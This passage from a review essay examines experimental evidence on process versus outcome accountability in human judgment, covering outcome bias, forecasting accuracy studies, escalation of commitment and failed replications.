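
The most direct remedy is to have evaluators judge a decision before they learn how it turned out. Brownback and Kuhn tested this by showing some principals the result only after they had chosen a punishment, so luck could not affect the punishment. Effort also seemed to matter more. Each number the agent bought reduced the punishment by $0.57, compared with $0.36 when principals knew the result. That response is 58% stronger, although the paper's introduction describes it as twice as strong. The estimate is uncertain because each group had only 33 principals. A difference this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time, or 13% by a more cautious method.

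Letting other principals choose whether to see the result before punishing did not prevent the bias. Nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked when it cost 25 cents. The punishments in this group hardly depended on effort. Agents understood the bias better than principals did. When agents controlled the information, they revealed 85% of wins but only 46% of losses, and showing a win reduced their punishment.

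Drawing attention to the decision-maker's reasons may also help. Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and others (2016), who reduced outcome bias by making people's intentions more prominent before anyone rated their decisions. Baron and Hershey similarly suggested that when a decision turns out badly, people analyze it again from the decision-maker's point of view at the time, but they did not test this.

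Evaluators who never learn the result also lose any fair evidence it contains about the decision. They could instead record a rating first, then learn the result and justify any change by naming what the result revealed about the decision-maker's information or methods. These experiments did not test that procedure.

Hiding the result is harder when an organization reviews only its failures, because reviewers can guess the result from being asked for a review. Baron and Hershey remark that governments don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. To keep reviewers from guessing, an organization would have to give them some successful decisions too, and they might find a few poor decisions among those that turned out well only by luck.

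## Laboratory tests of whether process accountability improves accuracy

Organizations ask people to explain their methods partly in the hope that they will judge better in the first place. This could work even if evaluators assess the explanations poorly, for instance because of outcome bias. Psychologists have tested it with questions that have known answers. They tell some participants that they will have to explain their reasoning and others that only their accuracy counts, then compare the two groups' scores.

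Some of the best-known results in favor of process accountability are weaker than they appear. Sluga repeated one of the experiments and found an effect about half as large as the original.

### What improved in the 1996 experiments

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) made one of the earliest comparisons of process and outcome accountability, and later reviewers usually cite it as evidence that process accountability improves probability judgments. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) describes the 1996 results more cautiously, reporting that process accountability did not affect overall accuracy and improved only calibration in one experiment and only discrimination in another.

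Calibration is the match between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. To see the difference, imagine three forecasters who each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out to be "yes":

| Forecaster | Probability of "yes" | How often the answer was "yes" | Average Brier score |
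|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% on half the questions, 10% on the rest | 70% and 30% | 0.50 |
| Ben | 50% on every question | 50% | 0.50 |
| Clara | 70% on half the questions, 30% on the rest | 70% and 30% | 0.42 |

Anna can tell likely events from unlikely ones, but she is overconfident. Ben is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the events apart. Anna and Ben get the same score. Clara sorts the questions exactly as Anna does and is also well calibrated, so she scores better than both.

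The Brier score depends only on these two qualities and on how unpredictable the events are, so people who improve at one should become more accurate overall unless they get worse at the other. The gains in the 1996 experiments were therefore probably either too small to show up in overall accuracy or offset by a loss in the other quality. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also found a different benefit in each experiment, so neither confirmed the other's result.

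Hoffmann and colleagues also note that process-accountable participants in the 1996 study considered irrelevant information more often. For example, someone who must explain why she thinks a stranger owns a car may mention not only his income but also his taste in music, which is probably irrelevant. Using more information in this way doesn't necessarily make her guess more accurate.

Patil and colleagues also criticize the 1996 study, among others, for promising the process group an interview and the outcome group only a bonus.

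### Clues that add up and clues that interact

In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe and his co-authors asked participants to imagine they were marketing managers and predict the popularity of phones for elderly people. The phones differed in color, size, shape and keyboard layout. After each prediction, participants saw the phone's actual popularity, so they could learn from experience.

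Suppose, to keep things simple, that only color and size matter. Popularity could depend on them in either of these ways (the numbers are invented):

| Phone | Popularity if features add up | Popularity if features interact |
|---|---|---|
| Red, small | 2 | 2 |
| Blue, small | 5 | 7 |
| Red, large | 4 | 7 |
| Blue, large | 7 | 2 |

In what psychologists call an elemental task, each feature adds a fixed number of points. For example, being blue is always worth 3 points and being large is always worth 2. Participants can learn these values and add them up, a strategy called cue abstraction.

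Cue abstraction fails if the features interact. Blue and red phones both have an average popularity of 4.5, as do large and small phones, so only the combination of features matters. Psychologists call such tasks configural. People tend to solve them by exemplar memory, which means remembering phones they have already seen and guessing that a new one will be about as popular as the phones it most resembles.

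De Langhe and colleagues found that process accountability produced more accurate judgments than outcome accountability in elemental tasks but not in configural ones. They concluded that having to justify a judgment improves cue abstraction but doesn't change how people use their memory. Patil and colleagues later wrote that outcome accountability improved performance in configural tasks, but Sluga describes the two groups as about equally accurate in those tasks, as do Hoffmann and colleagues.

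The benefit also varied between people. Hoffmann and colleagues report that participants who scored low on a scale of rational thinking applied cue abstraction more consistently when they were held accountable for their process. Accountability may therefore have prompted less analytical people to do what more analytical people would have done anyway.

The two groups were more alike than those in many earlier experiments. In the version that Sluga later copied, everyone could be picked for a bonus. The process group was told that they would see one of the phones again and would have to justify how they could determine its popularity. Their bonus would depend only on the quality of their argument, while the outcome group's depended only on accuracy.

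These instructions may still have given the process group a useful hint. People who know they will have to explain how to work out a phone's popularity can guess that there is a rule to find, and in an elemental task there is one. Telling the outcome group that every feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount might have helped them just as much.

### Explaining judgments about poisonous bugs

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether having to justify judgments really pushes people towards cue abstraction. If it does, it should help in an elemental task and do harm in a configural one. They asked participants to estimate how poisonous various imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50 milligrams per liter. Four numbers from 0 to 5 described the length of each bug's legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on its back. The poison level y depended on those numbers (x₁ to x₄) as follows:

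Elemental task: y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

Configural task: y = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5

In the elemental task, raising x₃ from 0 to 4 always adds 8 milligrams. In the configural task, the same increase adds about 1 milligram if the other three numbers are zero, but about 24 if x₁ and x₂ are both 5 and x₄ is zero.

Everyone made 250 practice judgments and saw the correct answer after each one. After 20 of these judgments, chosen at random, members of the justification group had to explain their estimate so that another person could reach the same number. The closer the other person came to their estimate, the better their chance of winning a €50 voucher. In the configural task, Hoffmann and colleagues also asked a separate group to divide some of their estimates into the contribution of each feature, to check whether merely putting a judgment into words changed it.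 Finally, participants judged 15 new bugs without getting feedback or having to explain their estimates.

| Task | What participants had to do | Number of people | Average error on new bugs | Share who seemed to use cue abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Justify some estimates | 49 | 6.2 | 49% |
| Configural | Divide some estimates into parts | 47 | 5.7 | 36% |
| Configural | Neither | 48 | 5.5 | 44% |
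| Elemental | Justify some estimates | 55 | 6.2 | 78% |
| Elemental | No justification | 55 | 5.8 | 87% |

People who had to justify their estimates made slightly larger errors in both tasks, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In the elemental task, where Hoffmann and colleagues had expected a benefit, the results on new bugs were about 11 times more likely if justification made no difference than if it improved accuracy. Justification didn't make people use cue abstraction more often or more consistently. Most people in the elemental task used it anyway, which left little room for an increase.

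Based on a rough estimate from the published averages and standard deviations, justification is unlikely to have reduced the average error in the elemental task by more than about 0.3 milligrams, which is 5% of the error in the group that did not have to justify its judgments. The estimate for the configural task is less precise, and justification could have increased the average error there by as much as 1.7 milligrams.

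Participants rated their confidence by guessing how far off each estimate was. Having to explain an estimate made them expect a slightly larger error just afterward, but it did not make them more accurate.

Hoffmann and colleagues also scored the explanations by how much information they contained. These scores had almost no relation to accuracy at the end of practice, with correlations of −0.03 in the configural task and 0.16 in the elemental one. Only about 50 people explained their judgments in each experiment, so a moderate relation could have gone unnoticed. Still, an evaluator who rated fuller explanations higher would have learned little about which participants judged well.

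These experiments did not directly compare process and outcome accountability, because the control groups were not told they would have to answer for their judgments. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers may have found a difference between the two because outcome accountability makes judgments worse, not because process accountability makes them better. But the control groups were also paid for each accurate estimate, so they were partly accountable for outcomes, as Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge. On this reading, the justification groups were under something like hybrid accountability, and asking them for explanations did not improve accuracy beyond what payment alone achieved.

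The demand for explanations may also have been too mild to have an effect. Participants had to explain only 8% of their practice judgments, and they did not expect to meet the person they explained them to.

### Repeating the phone experiment

Sluga followed the original experiment more closely. He recruited from the same volunteer pool as de Langhe and colleagues, copied their accountability instructions word for word and had one of the original researchers review his materials. He also created a version in which two of the phones' four features were unrelated to popularity, since many real decisions involve some useless information.

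Process accountability again appeared to improve people's predictions, but the effect was about half as large as before and the statistical evidence was much weaker. The process group also seemed to know more about which features mattered, and may have taken longer on each prediction.

Sluga also asked participants how confident they were that each prediction was close to the truth. Both groups were about equally well calibrated, whereas Siegel-Jacobs and Yates had found better calibration under process accountability in one of their experiments. This suggests that process accountability does not improve calibration on every task, though it does not refute the earlier result, because the tasks were different.

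In his 2021 dissertation, Sluga reported knowing of almost no independent replications of studies comparing process and outcome accountability. The only exception he named was the work of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues.

### When outcome accountability works better

In most of these experiments, participants had to find their own method. Organizations often prescribe one, which may be wrong. Sluga cites work by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) showing that outcome accountability leads to better performance when the prescribed method is wrong. This makes sense, because people who answer for results have more reason to look for a better method than people who answer for following the prescribed one.

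People who are accountable for their accuracy may also abandon a good method. Patil and colleagues describe an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), who gave participants a simple rule for making a judgment. Participants who were accountable for their accuracy were less likely to use the rule, because they tried to find something better. Whether this helps depends on how accurate the rule is. Suppose a rule gives the right answer to 70% of yes-or-no questions, and nothing else helps to predict the answer. Someone who overrides the rule in 30% of cases, hoping to spot the exceptions, will be right 58% of the time instead of 70%. But if the rule is right only 40% of the time, overriding it equally often raises accuracy to 46%.

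Outcome accountability may also help when people would do better to ignore some of the available information. Sluga studied choices between two options in two kinds of environment, one where weighing all the information about each option worked best and one where a shortcut called Take the Best did. People using this shortcut check the most reliable clue first and, if it favors one option, choose that option without looking further. For example, someone guessing which of two cities is larger might pick the one that is a national capital and ignore everything else. Participants had to work out from feedback which approach succeeded.

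Sluga reports preliminary evidence that people under outcome accountability adapted more quickly to the environment that favored the shortcut. One possible reason is that a shortcut is hard to defend to someone evaluating the process. Saying "I looked at one thing and ignored the rest" sounds careless, even if that is the most accurate method available. In such cases, process accountability may make work more thorough but less accurate.

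Other researchers have found cases in which scrutiny of people's process made them worse:

- DeCaro and colleagues filmed people as they learned to sort objects into categories. As Hoffmann and colleagues report, being on camera did no harm when people could sort the objects by a simple rule, but it slowed learning when they had to combine several features in a way that is hard to put into words. People on camera apparently kept looking for explicit rules.
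- Eskenazi, whose work Sluga describes, used puzzles in which people must find a word that connects several unrelated ones. People who had to answer for their process did worse than people who were not accountable at all.
- Slaughter, Bagger and Li found that process accountability can make people fall for the decoy effect, according to Patil and colleagues. The decoy effect occurs when adding an inferior option makes a similar but better option more attractive. For example, a shopper may start to prefer a $300 camera after seeing a slightly worse one for $320.

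The camera example suggests why this could happen. A reason can be easy to state but irrelevant to the choice. A shopper who must justify her choice can point out that the $300 camera clearly beats the $320 one, but that doesn't show it is better than a third camera at $200.

These results broadly fit the idea that process accountability makes people look for explicit reasons and use more information. This should help when the task has a rule that people can find and most of the information is useful, but may reduce accuracy otherwise. The idea doesn't explain every result, though. Hoffmann and colleagues chose a task in which cue abstraction would reduce accuracy, and found that people didn't use it more when they had to justify their estimates.

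### Stress and guidance

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates attributed poor judgment under outcome accountability to stress and a lack of guidance. Häusser and colleagues found similar stress under both kinds of accountability, but they asked people to come up with product ideas, so stress could still affect accuracy in other tasks.

The investment experiment by Dalla Via and colleagues offers better evidence about guidance. *How to improve project funding decisions*, by one of the researchers (van Rinsum, 2020), describes how 83 students imagined that they managed a clothing company that had tried longer opening hours for a year. The students studied the results and then decided how much more to invest in the project, up to €100,000. The best amount was €52,000. Students in the outcome group were judged only on how close they came to this amount, while those in the process group had to justify their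 decision in writing and were judged on their reasoning.

Half of each group received a diagram of how different parts of the business affect each other. It showed, for example, that on-time deliveries affect customer satisfaction, which affects income. In the outcome group, about 30% of people with the diagram found the best amount, compared with 5% of those without it. In the process group, an average of 33% found it, and the diagram made no difference.

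The outcome group therefore seems to have lacked knowledge of what to look at more than motivation. If so, an organization could get much of the benefit of process accountability by giving people better information, without asking them to justify anything. The diagram helped even though it oversimplified the real effects. But if the researchers divided the 83 students evenly, each of the four groups had only about 21 people, so 5% means one person and 30% means about six. The percentages also don't show how far off everyone else was.

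The process group had no more information about the business than the outcome group. Its members may have found the important facts because they searched harder, rather than because process accountability itself provided guidance.

### More systematic thinking

Several researchers have proposed that process accountability makes people think more systematically. Dalla Via and colleagues recorded students' eye movements and found that process accountability led to a more thorough search for information. But Sluga points out that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates used a related method and found no difference in how much information people gathered.

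In the phone experiments, de Langhe and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire on how analytically they had approached the task, and the process group scored higher. Sluga found a smaller difference in his replication and essentially none in his preliminary study of choices between two options.

A weakness of the questionnaire is that people who have just learned that someone will judge their reasoning may be more inclined to say they reasoned carefully, whether or not they did. Eye movements are harder to fake, but they show only what people looked at, not how they interpreted it. The bug experiments, in which Hoffmann and colleagues inferred each person's strategy from their estimates, come closer to measuring how people thought, but they provide no support for the theory.

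If more systematic thinking explains the benefit, people may not need an evaluator to get it. Hoffmann and colleagues cite studies by Ashton in which people judged more accurately when they stated their reasons, even without social pressure. A forecaster could do this privately by writing down her reasons for each probability before submitting it. But participants in the bug experiments also stated reasons and did not improve, so stating reasons doesn't reliably help either.

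### Trust and distrust

According to Patil and colleagues, whether a demand for accountability conveys respect or distrust may matter more than whether people answer for process or outcome. The wording of the demand may matter, and so may whether the evaluator seems sympathetic, skeptical or hostile and whether he has higher status than the person being judged.

If they are right, process accountability should lose its advantage when it implies distrust. An employee will probably notice if her manager monitors every step of her work because he thinks she is incompetent. Patil and colleagues cite experiments in which close monitoring that signaled distrust made people less creative and less trustworthy. By the same reasoning, outcome accountability might work well if the manager says he trusts the employee to find her own way to a goal.

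They link these effects to empowerment, by which they mean that people find their work meaningful, feel competent at it, have some control over how they do it and believe it makes a difference. They expect empowered people to question poor procedures even under process accountability, and to pay attention to their methods even under outcome accountability.

The monitoring experiments did not test these predictions, because they measured creativity and trustworthiness rather than accuracy and did not compare process with outcome accountability. The bug experiments provide weak evidence against the idea that a respectful request is enough to improve judgment. Hoffmann and colleagues asked people to explain their estimates so that someone else could use them, which treats participants as having knowledge worth passing on, but accuracy did not improve. However, they did not measure how participants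 interpreted the request.

Sluga suggests testing the hypothesis with existing studies. Researchers could collect the instructions from many experiments, ask new participants how empowering each set seems, and check whether those ratings predict which experiments found large effects. A new experiment could be more decisive. For example, researchers could write a respectful and a distrustful version of both the process and the outcome instructions and randomly assign people to the four versions. If trust explains the earlier results, the two respectful groups should be about equally accurate, and both should be more accurate than the distrustful groups.

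### Why the results disagree

Sluga argues that results about accountability may fail to hold up for several reasons, one of which is that researchers use the labels "process accountability" and "outcome accountability" loosely. To create process accountability, de Langhe and colleagues asked participants for an argument about one phone at the end, Hoffmann and colleagues asked for 20 explanations along the way, and DeCaro and colleagues pointed a camera at participants. Until researchers know which of these features matter, they cannot say whether two experiments with conflicting results tested the same thing.

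A researcher who follows an earlier experiment's script exactly can also get a different result because accountability is a social situation. Participants may respond to things missing from the script, such as the experimenter's behaviour or the university where the experiment takes place. Tetlock and colleagues showed in 1989 that people shift their opinions towards those of their audience, and participants who think they can tell what an experimenter wants may do the same.

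The published results may also be a biased selection. Sluga notes that researchers in general have more incentive to publish a clear effect that agrees with earlier work than a study that found no effect. If they leave such studies unpublished, the remaining ones will make an effect look larger and more reliable than it is.

If journals publish only studies that find a statistically significant benefit, process accountability could look twice as effective as it is. Suppose it improves accuracy by 0.25 standard deviations, and many researchers test it with 50 people in each group. Their results will vary by chance, and only about 24% of the studies will find a significant benefit. The average benefit in those studies will be about 0.51 standard deviations. Someone who repeats a published experiment should therefore expect to find an effect about half as large, even if the original researchers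 did nothing wrong.

Sluga found about half the original effect. Publication bias could explain the difference, but so could chance or some change in the participants. He doesn't count the unpublished studies of accountability, and without such a count nobody can say how far the published average is from the true effect.

Flexible analysis can add to the problem, because a researcher who measures several aspects of judgment can emphasize whichever one improved. With three unrelated measures and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 14% chance that at least one will show a significant difference even if accountability has no effect. Measures such as accuracy and calibration overlap, so the chance would be somewhat lower for them. This is another reason to be careful with the 1996 results, in which a different measure improved each time.

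Sluga recommends that researchers share their data and full instructions and use registered reports more often. In a registered report, a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone collects the data, so it cannot later reject the study for finding that the two groups were equally accurate.

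## Laboratory tests of escalation and defensiveness

According to the received view, outcome accountability also does harm, because people who answer for results become defensive and keep putting resources into failing courses of action that they chose earlier. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on this second behavior, which is called escalation of commitment.

### The standard experiment

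Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play the part of someone who decides on a company's investments. The experiment had three steps:

1. The participant chose which division of the company should receive money, or learned that someone else had already chosen.
2. The participant learned whether that division had since done well or badly.
3. The participant decided how much more money to give it.

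After a failure, participants who had chosen the division themselves gave it significantly more money than those who had not. After a success, it made no difference who had chosen. Staw concluded that people responsible for a bad choice spent more to justify it.

Participants in escalation experiments may invest less after bad news than before, so the word "escalation" can be misleading. In *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, Pala, Vriens and Vennix asked business students to imagine that they sat on the board of a supermarket chain and strongly supported a discount strategy. The students wrote a paragraph on why the strategy was good, invested up to €1 million in it and then heard that it was doing badly. Those who received no further help cut their average investment from about €774,000 to €624,000. Pala and colleagues had no group of less committed people for comparison,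 so we can't tell whether €624,000 was too much. Staw's design included such a group, which is why it became the standard one.

### Why people might keep investing

Staw attributes escalation to self-justification. Admitting that an investment was a mistake is unpleasant, and people can put it off by continuing to invest. *Sunk costs and the need for justification* (Rausch, Wall and Mödritscher, 2012) distinguishes between justifying a choice to oneself and justifying it to others. If justifying it to others matters, people should escalate more when they have to answer to someone.

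According to Tetlock and colleagues, participants in Fox and Staw's 1979 study were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a skeptical board of directors. Accountable participants also found it harder than others to write off money already spent and to admit a mistake.

An insecure manager may have a rational, if selfish, reason to continue a failing project. Suppose he has spent $10 million on it. Finishing it would cost another $5 million, with a 20% chance of bringing in $20 million and an 80% chance of bringing in nothing. He should stop, because the average return from finishing is only $4 million. But if the board will fire him unless the project makes a profit overall, he will certainly lose his job if he stops, and has a 20% chance of keeping it if he continues. A board that rewarded and punished him in proportion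 to the money he made or lost would remove this reason. So the harm in this example comes from a particular kind of outcome accountability, in which the board punishes a large loss no more than a small one.

Brockner (1992), in *The Escalation of Commitment to a Failing Course of Action*, reviewed evidence that self-justification explains at least part of escalation, and discussed rival explanations, some of which would replace it entirely. One rival is that people who choose an option like it more, so they would appear to escalate even without self-justification. Suppose half the participants prefer each of two divisions, and that when the chosen division fails, participants give it $12 million if they preferred it from the start and $8 million if they did not. Those who chose the division themselves will give an average of $12 million, while those who take over someone else's choice will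 give an average of $10 million, because only half of them would have made the same choice.

There is some evidence against this explanation. Researchers often tell participants that they made the first choice, so the participants have no earlier preference that could explain their behavior. *Process Accountability as a De-Escalation Technique*, by Moser, Wolff and Soucek, cites a meta-analysis by Sleesman and others (2012) which found that this works as well as a real choice. However, people may still form a better opinion of a project once they hear that they picked it.

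### Six ways to make people stop

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six techniques for reducing commitment to a losing course of action. Their results, as Pala and colleagues summarize them, were:

| Technique | What it involved | Effect on further investment |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough decision-making | Participants outlined the pros and cons of each option before deciding | No clear reduction |
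| Minimum goals | Participants set target levels below which they would change the policy | Reduced it |
| Threat reduction | Researchers made a bad result less threatening to participants' image of themselves and to their standing with others | Reduced it |
| Self-diagnosticity | Researchers said that the decisions were a reliable sign of ability | Not among the techniques that worked |
| Process accountability | Researchers said that they would evaluate how participants decided | Reduced it |
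| Outcome accountability | Researchers said that they would evaluate how well the initial investment had worked | Tended to increase it |

Simonson and Staw expected the first two techniques to make people think more accurately and the third to weaken the need for self-justification. The last three could help by encouraging accuracy, but could also give people more to justify.

Setting a minimum target helped, but listing pros and cons did not. Simonson and Staw suggested that a general instruction to be thorough is too vague, and that people may need to know which parts of a decision to look at. Pala and colleagues think the results also support the self-justification account, since making failure less threatening reduced investment and holding people accountable for outcomes increased it.

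This became one of the main pieces of evidence for the received view. A volume from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cites Simonson and Staw for the claim that accountability can make people more defensive and more committed to sunk costs (money already spent that cannot be recovered).

Even if the result is right, it does not show that process accountability improves decisions. Escalation experiments usually have no correct amount to invest, unlike the clothing-company experiment by Dalla Via and colleagues, in which the researchers could measure how far each student was from the best amount. People who invest less may have judged the project better, or they may just have become more cautious. Moser and colleagues raise similar doubts about the 1992 result. They suggest that process accountability might confuse people, make them want to escape an unpleasant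 situation or lead them to give up at the first bad news.

The two groups also differed in whether they could still affect their evaluation. The outcome group expected to be evaluated on their *initial* investment, which had already gone badly. The process group expected to be evaluated on how they made decisions, and they still had one to make. The outcome group may therefore have invested more because they were accountable for a past choice, rather than because they were accountable for results.

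### The result fails to replicate

Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, originally planned to extend this work by testing whether the effect of one kind of accountability depends on the other, which would have helped explain hybrid accountability. They first had to reproduce the original effects, so they kept their materials and procedure as close to the 1992 experiment as they could. Neither process nor outcome accountability affected how much people invested.

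They then ran a second experiment with more participants and a stronger accountability manipulation than Simonson and Staw had used, and again found no effect of either kind. This makes it less likely that the first experiment found no effect simply because participants hardly noticed the instructions.

Two such results don't prove that accountability has no effect, because experiments easily miss small effects. An experiment with 50 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, but it would need almost 400 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. Still, a tiny effect would not be enough to support the received view, which organizations have used as a reason to choose one system of evaluation over another. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a public record of repeated studies, lists no other attempt to repeat *Deescalation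 strategies*, so the direct evidence is one positive experiment and two negative ones.

Some of the same researchers also found no effect of accountability on loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Vieider had reported in 2009 that holding people accountable makes them less loss averse. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) tested whether process or outcome accountability was responsible, and neither had any effect in two experiments. All three researchers also worked on the escalation project, so the two sets of null results are not fully independent. If something about their methods keeps participants from feeling accountable, it could have affected both.

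### Whether people escalate at all

Recent attempts to repeat Staw's escalation experiment have had mixed results, though management researchers had for decades treated escalation as one of the most robust errors in decision-making. These results matter here because accountability can reduce escalation only if people escalate without it.

Białek and colleagues, in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), found no evidence of escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in projects that looked more promising. They also tested whether people who are good with numbers, or who tend to question their first intuition, escalate less, but neither trait predicted how participants behaved. If the researchers divided participants evenly among four groups like Staw's, the crucial comparison was between two groups of about 90 people. That would give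 an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller one.

Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, ran two experiments with mixed results. In the first, they found no evidence that the effect was stable over time. Staw himself had run into this problem in 1977, when he and Fox followed participants through three decisions and the extra investment disappeared after the first. This fits poorly with a theory about people who get stuck in failing projects, since they would have to keep making the same mistake.

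The most recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), is more favorable. This preregistered work reports partial support for Staw's findings on personal responsibility.

A meta-analysis can't resolve this, because publication bias may have inflated its average. Together, the replications suggest that being responsible for a bad choice makes people persist in some situations, but less reliably than researchers once thought. The evidence that accountability changes how long they persist is even weaker.

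### Process accountability over several decisions

In most escalation experiments, participants hear bad news once and make one further decision. Moser, Wolff and Soucek thought this might hide the effect of process accountability. A supervisor who must later explain why she fired a new employee will want more than one bad report. To get more, she has to keep him on, and she then has another decision to defend each month.

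The researchers recruited 93 students and analyzed the results of 76, leaving out those who had taken part in similar studies or had trouble with the language. Participants played managers at a chemical company who were mentoring a trainee through a 22-month program. At each of eight stages, they saw the titles of five or six messages about the trainee, most of them negative, and could open any of them. They then decided whether to keep him, dismiss him or transfer him to another department.

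One group learned that a committee had selected the trainee. A second group learned that they had selected him. A third group learned that they had selected him and would have to explain the quality of their decision process to a committee of experts.

| Group | Number of people | Average persistence | Bias towards good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee selected the trainee | 25 | 3.88 | −0.17 |
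| Participant selected the trainee | 25 | 5.12 | −0.04 |
| Participant selected the trainee and answered for process | 26 | 4.73 | −0.43 |

A persistence score of 1 means the participant ended the mentoring at the first stage, and a score of 9 means the participant kept the trainee to the end. A negative number in the last column means participants preferred bad news, after adjusting for how much of each kind of news was available.

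Moser and colleagues concluded that process accountability reduced escalation, mainly from the fourth stage onwards, but their data support only part of this. People who believed they had selected the trainee kept him longer than people who believed a committee had, which is the usual escalation effect. Among those who believed they had selected him, people who also had to account for their process gave up on him an average of 0.39 stages sooner than those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the true effect could be anywhere from 1.9 stages sooner to 1.1 stages later.

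The researchers based their conclusion on two other comparisons. The first combined the process group with the group whose trainee a committee had selected, and compared them with the remaining group. The second tested whether the three groups came in the expected order, with the process group in the middle. Its result depends almost entirely on the groups at the two ends. The estimate, 0.39 on the scale of the statistical model, is exactly half the estimated difference between them, 0.78. Neither comparison isolates the effect of process accountability, and the tests for the later stages used the same two.

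The evidence that process accountability changed what people read is stronger. Among participants who thought they had selected the trainee, those who answered for their process were much less likely to favor good news, especially in the first three stages. Participants in general favored good news more in later stages, and those who favored it early were more likely to keep the trainee. But the researchers told only the process group to gather information carefully and weigh the arguments. Those instructions may have led people to read the bad news even if no one was going to check.

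It is also unclear how often people in escalation experiments favor good news. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no such bias in how people searched for information, contrary to a well-known earlier study. Moser and colleagues suggest that the bias takes several rounds of decisions to develop, which would fit their own results.

### Answering for what one can no longer change

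Tetlock and colleagues' 1989 experiment on political opinions tested defensiveness more directly, by looking at how people think after taking a position. The participants had not invested any money, and nothing had failed. Those who expected to justify their opinions to another person signed their names and knew that person would see their answers.

Tetlock and colleagues expected that taking a position would simplify everyone's thinking, because people like to feel consistent, and that an audience would strengthen this effect. But the effect appeared only in people with an audience, so in this experiment people hardened their opinions to look consistent to others rather than to feel consistent themselves. That does not fit easily with the idea that people escalate to justify a choice to themselves, although marking an opinion on a scale is a much weaker commitment than making a decision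 that loses a company's money.

There were no results to judge, so defensive bolstering doesn't require outcome accountability. Having to defend something they have already done seems to be enough to make people do it. Tetlock made the same point to Government Executive, attributing the reaction to being accountable for something one can't change. He linked it to older research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with what they have done.

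Outcome accountability often involves justifying a decision after the fact, because the result comes after the decision. But each can occur without the other. A salesperson who knows in January that her bonus will depend on the year's sales is accountable for an outcome, but she can still influence it. An official who must explain to an inquiry how he approved a bridge that later collapsed is under process accountability, though the process is already over. If defensiveness depends on timing, he should be more defensive than the salesperson, even though she is the one accountable for an outcome.

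*The de-escalation of commitment* (Moser, Wolff and Kraft, 2013) provides some support for the importance of timing. Participants escalated less when they were told, before deciding, that they would have to answer to an audience whose views they did not know, which is the form of accountability favored under Tetlock's social contingency model. Participants who were not accountable gave more nonrational reasons for not quitting. The experiment did not include accountability that begins after a decision, however, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the timing.

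Timing might also explain why earlier studies disagree. Rausch and colleagues point out that self-justification theory predicts more escalation when people must justify themselves to others, whereas several experiments found less. In their own study, 389 working people, most of them managers, and 88 students imagined leading the development of a new television. A competitor had just shown a better, cheaper one and had a 70% chance of reaching the market first. They found broad support for the sunk-cost effect. But the researchers told every participant that they were accountable for the project, so the results can't show whether accountability made people persist.

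Demanding explanations only for failures can also affect which projects people start. Suppose a safe project earns $40, while a risky one has an equal chance of earning $120 or losing $20, for an average of $50. Suppose also that having to justify oneself is as unpleasant as losing $25. Someone who must justify only losses will value the risky project at $37.50 and choose the safe one. Someone who must justify every project will value the risky one at $25 and the safe one at $15, and choose the risky one.

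*Experimental evidence on project choice and accountability* describes a laboratory test of several accountability rules. Some participants had to justify their choice only if they made a loss, and others always had to. Accountability made people less likely to choose the project with the higher return and higher risk, though the size of the effect varied. Someone who avoids a good project for this reason has no failure to explain, so an evaluator who looks for escalation will miss the problem.

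People held accountable for their decision process still react to results. In *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, Markman and Tetlock compared people who answered for their decision process with people who answered only for the bottom line. The process group reacted more strongly to how close the result had been. For example, their reactions to a clear win and a narrow one differed more. This may be useful when a close result reveals a risk, such as a loose part on a spacecraft, but a close result that depended on a coin toss reveals nothing.

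### Limiting escalation without accountability

Several techniques for limiting escalation don't depend on what people are accountable for. Pala and colleagues gave some students a diagram of how parts of the supermarket business affect each other, and others a plain list of important factors. After the bad news, the average investment was €433,000 with the diagram, €489,000 with the list and €624,000 with neither. The list's benefit was less certain than the diagram's, but the two did not clearly differ. In the clothing-company experiment, a diagram also helped people who were accountable only for outcomes.

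Rausch and colleagues found that telling people more about the consequences of their decision was not enough to stop escalation. Pala and colleagues report that Boulding and others reached a similar conclusion in 1997 about products that were failing after launch. New information was not enough because managers distorted it to fit their earlier choice. The methods that worked best were committing in advance to a stopping rule and giving the later decision to someone who had not made the first. Pala and colleagues warn that a fixed stopping rule can keep people from working out why a project is in trouble, and a new manager has to learn what the old one already knew.

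## A ten-month forecasting tournament that compared the two

Most experiments on accountability last a single session, so they can't show what happens when people answer for their work month after month. Chang and colleagues also objected that the tasks usually left little to chance, and that the experimenters knew in advance both the right answers and the best way to reach them. In a forecasting tournament, luck matters, nobody knows the answers yet, and a method that worked last year may stop working.

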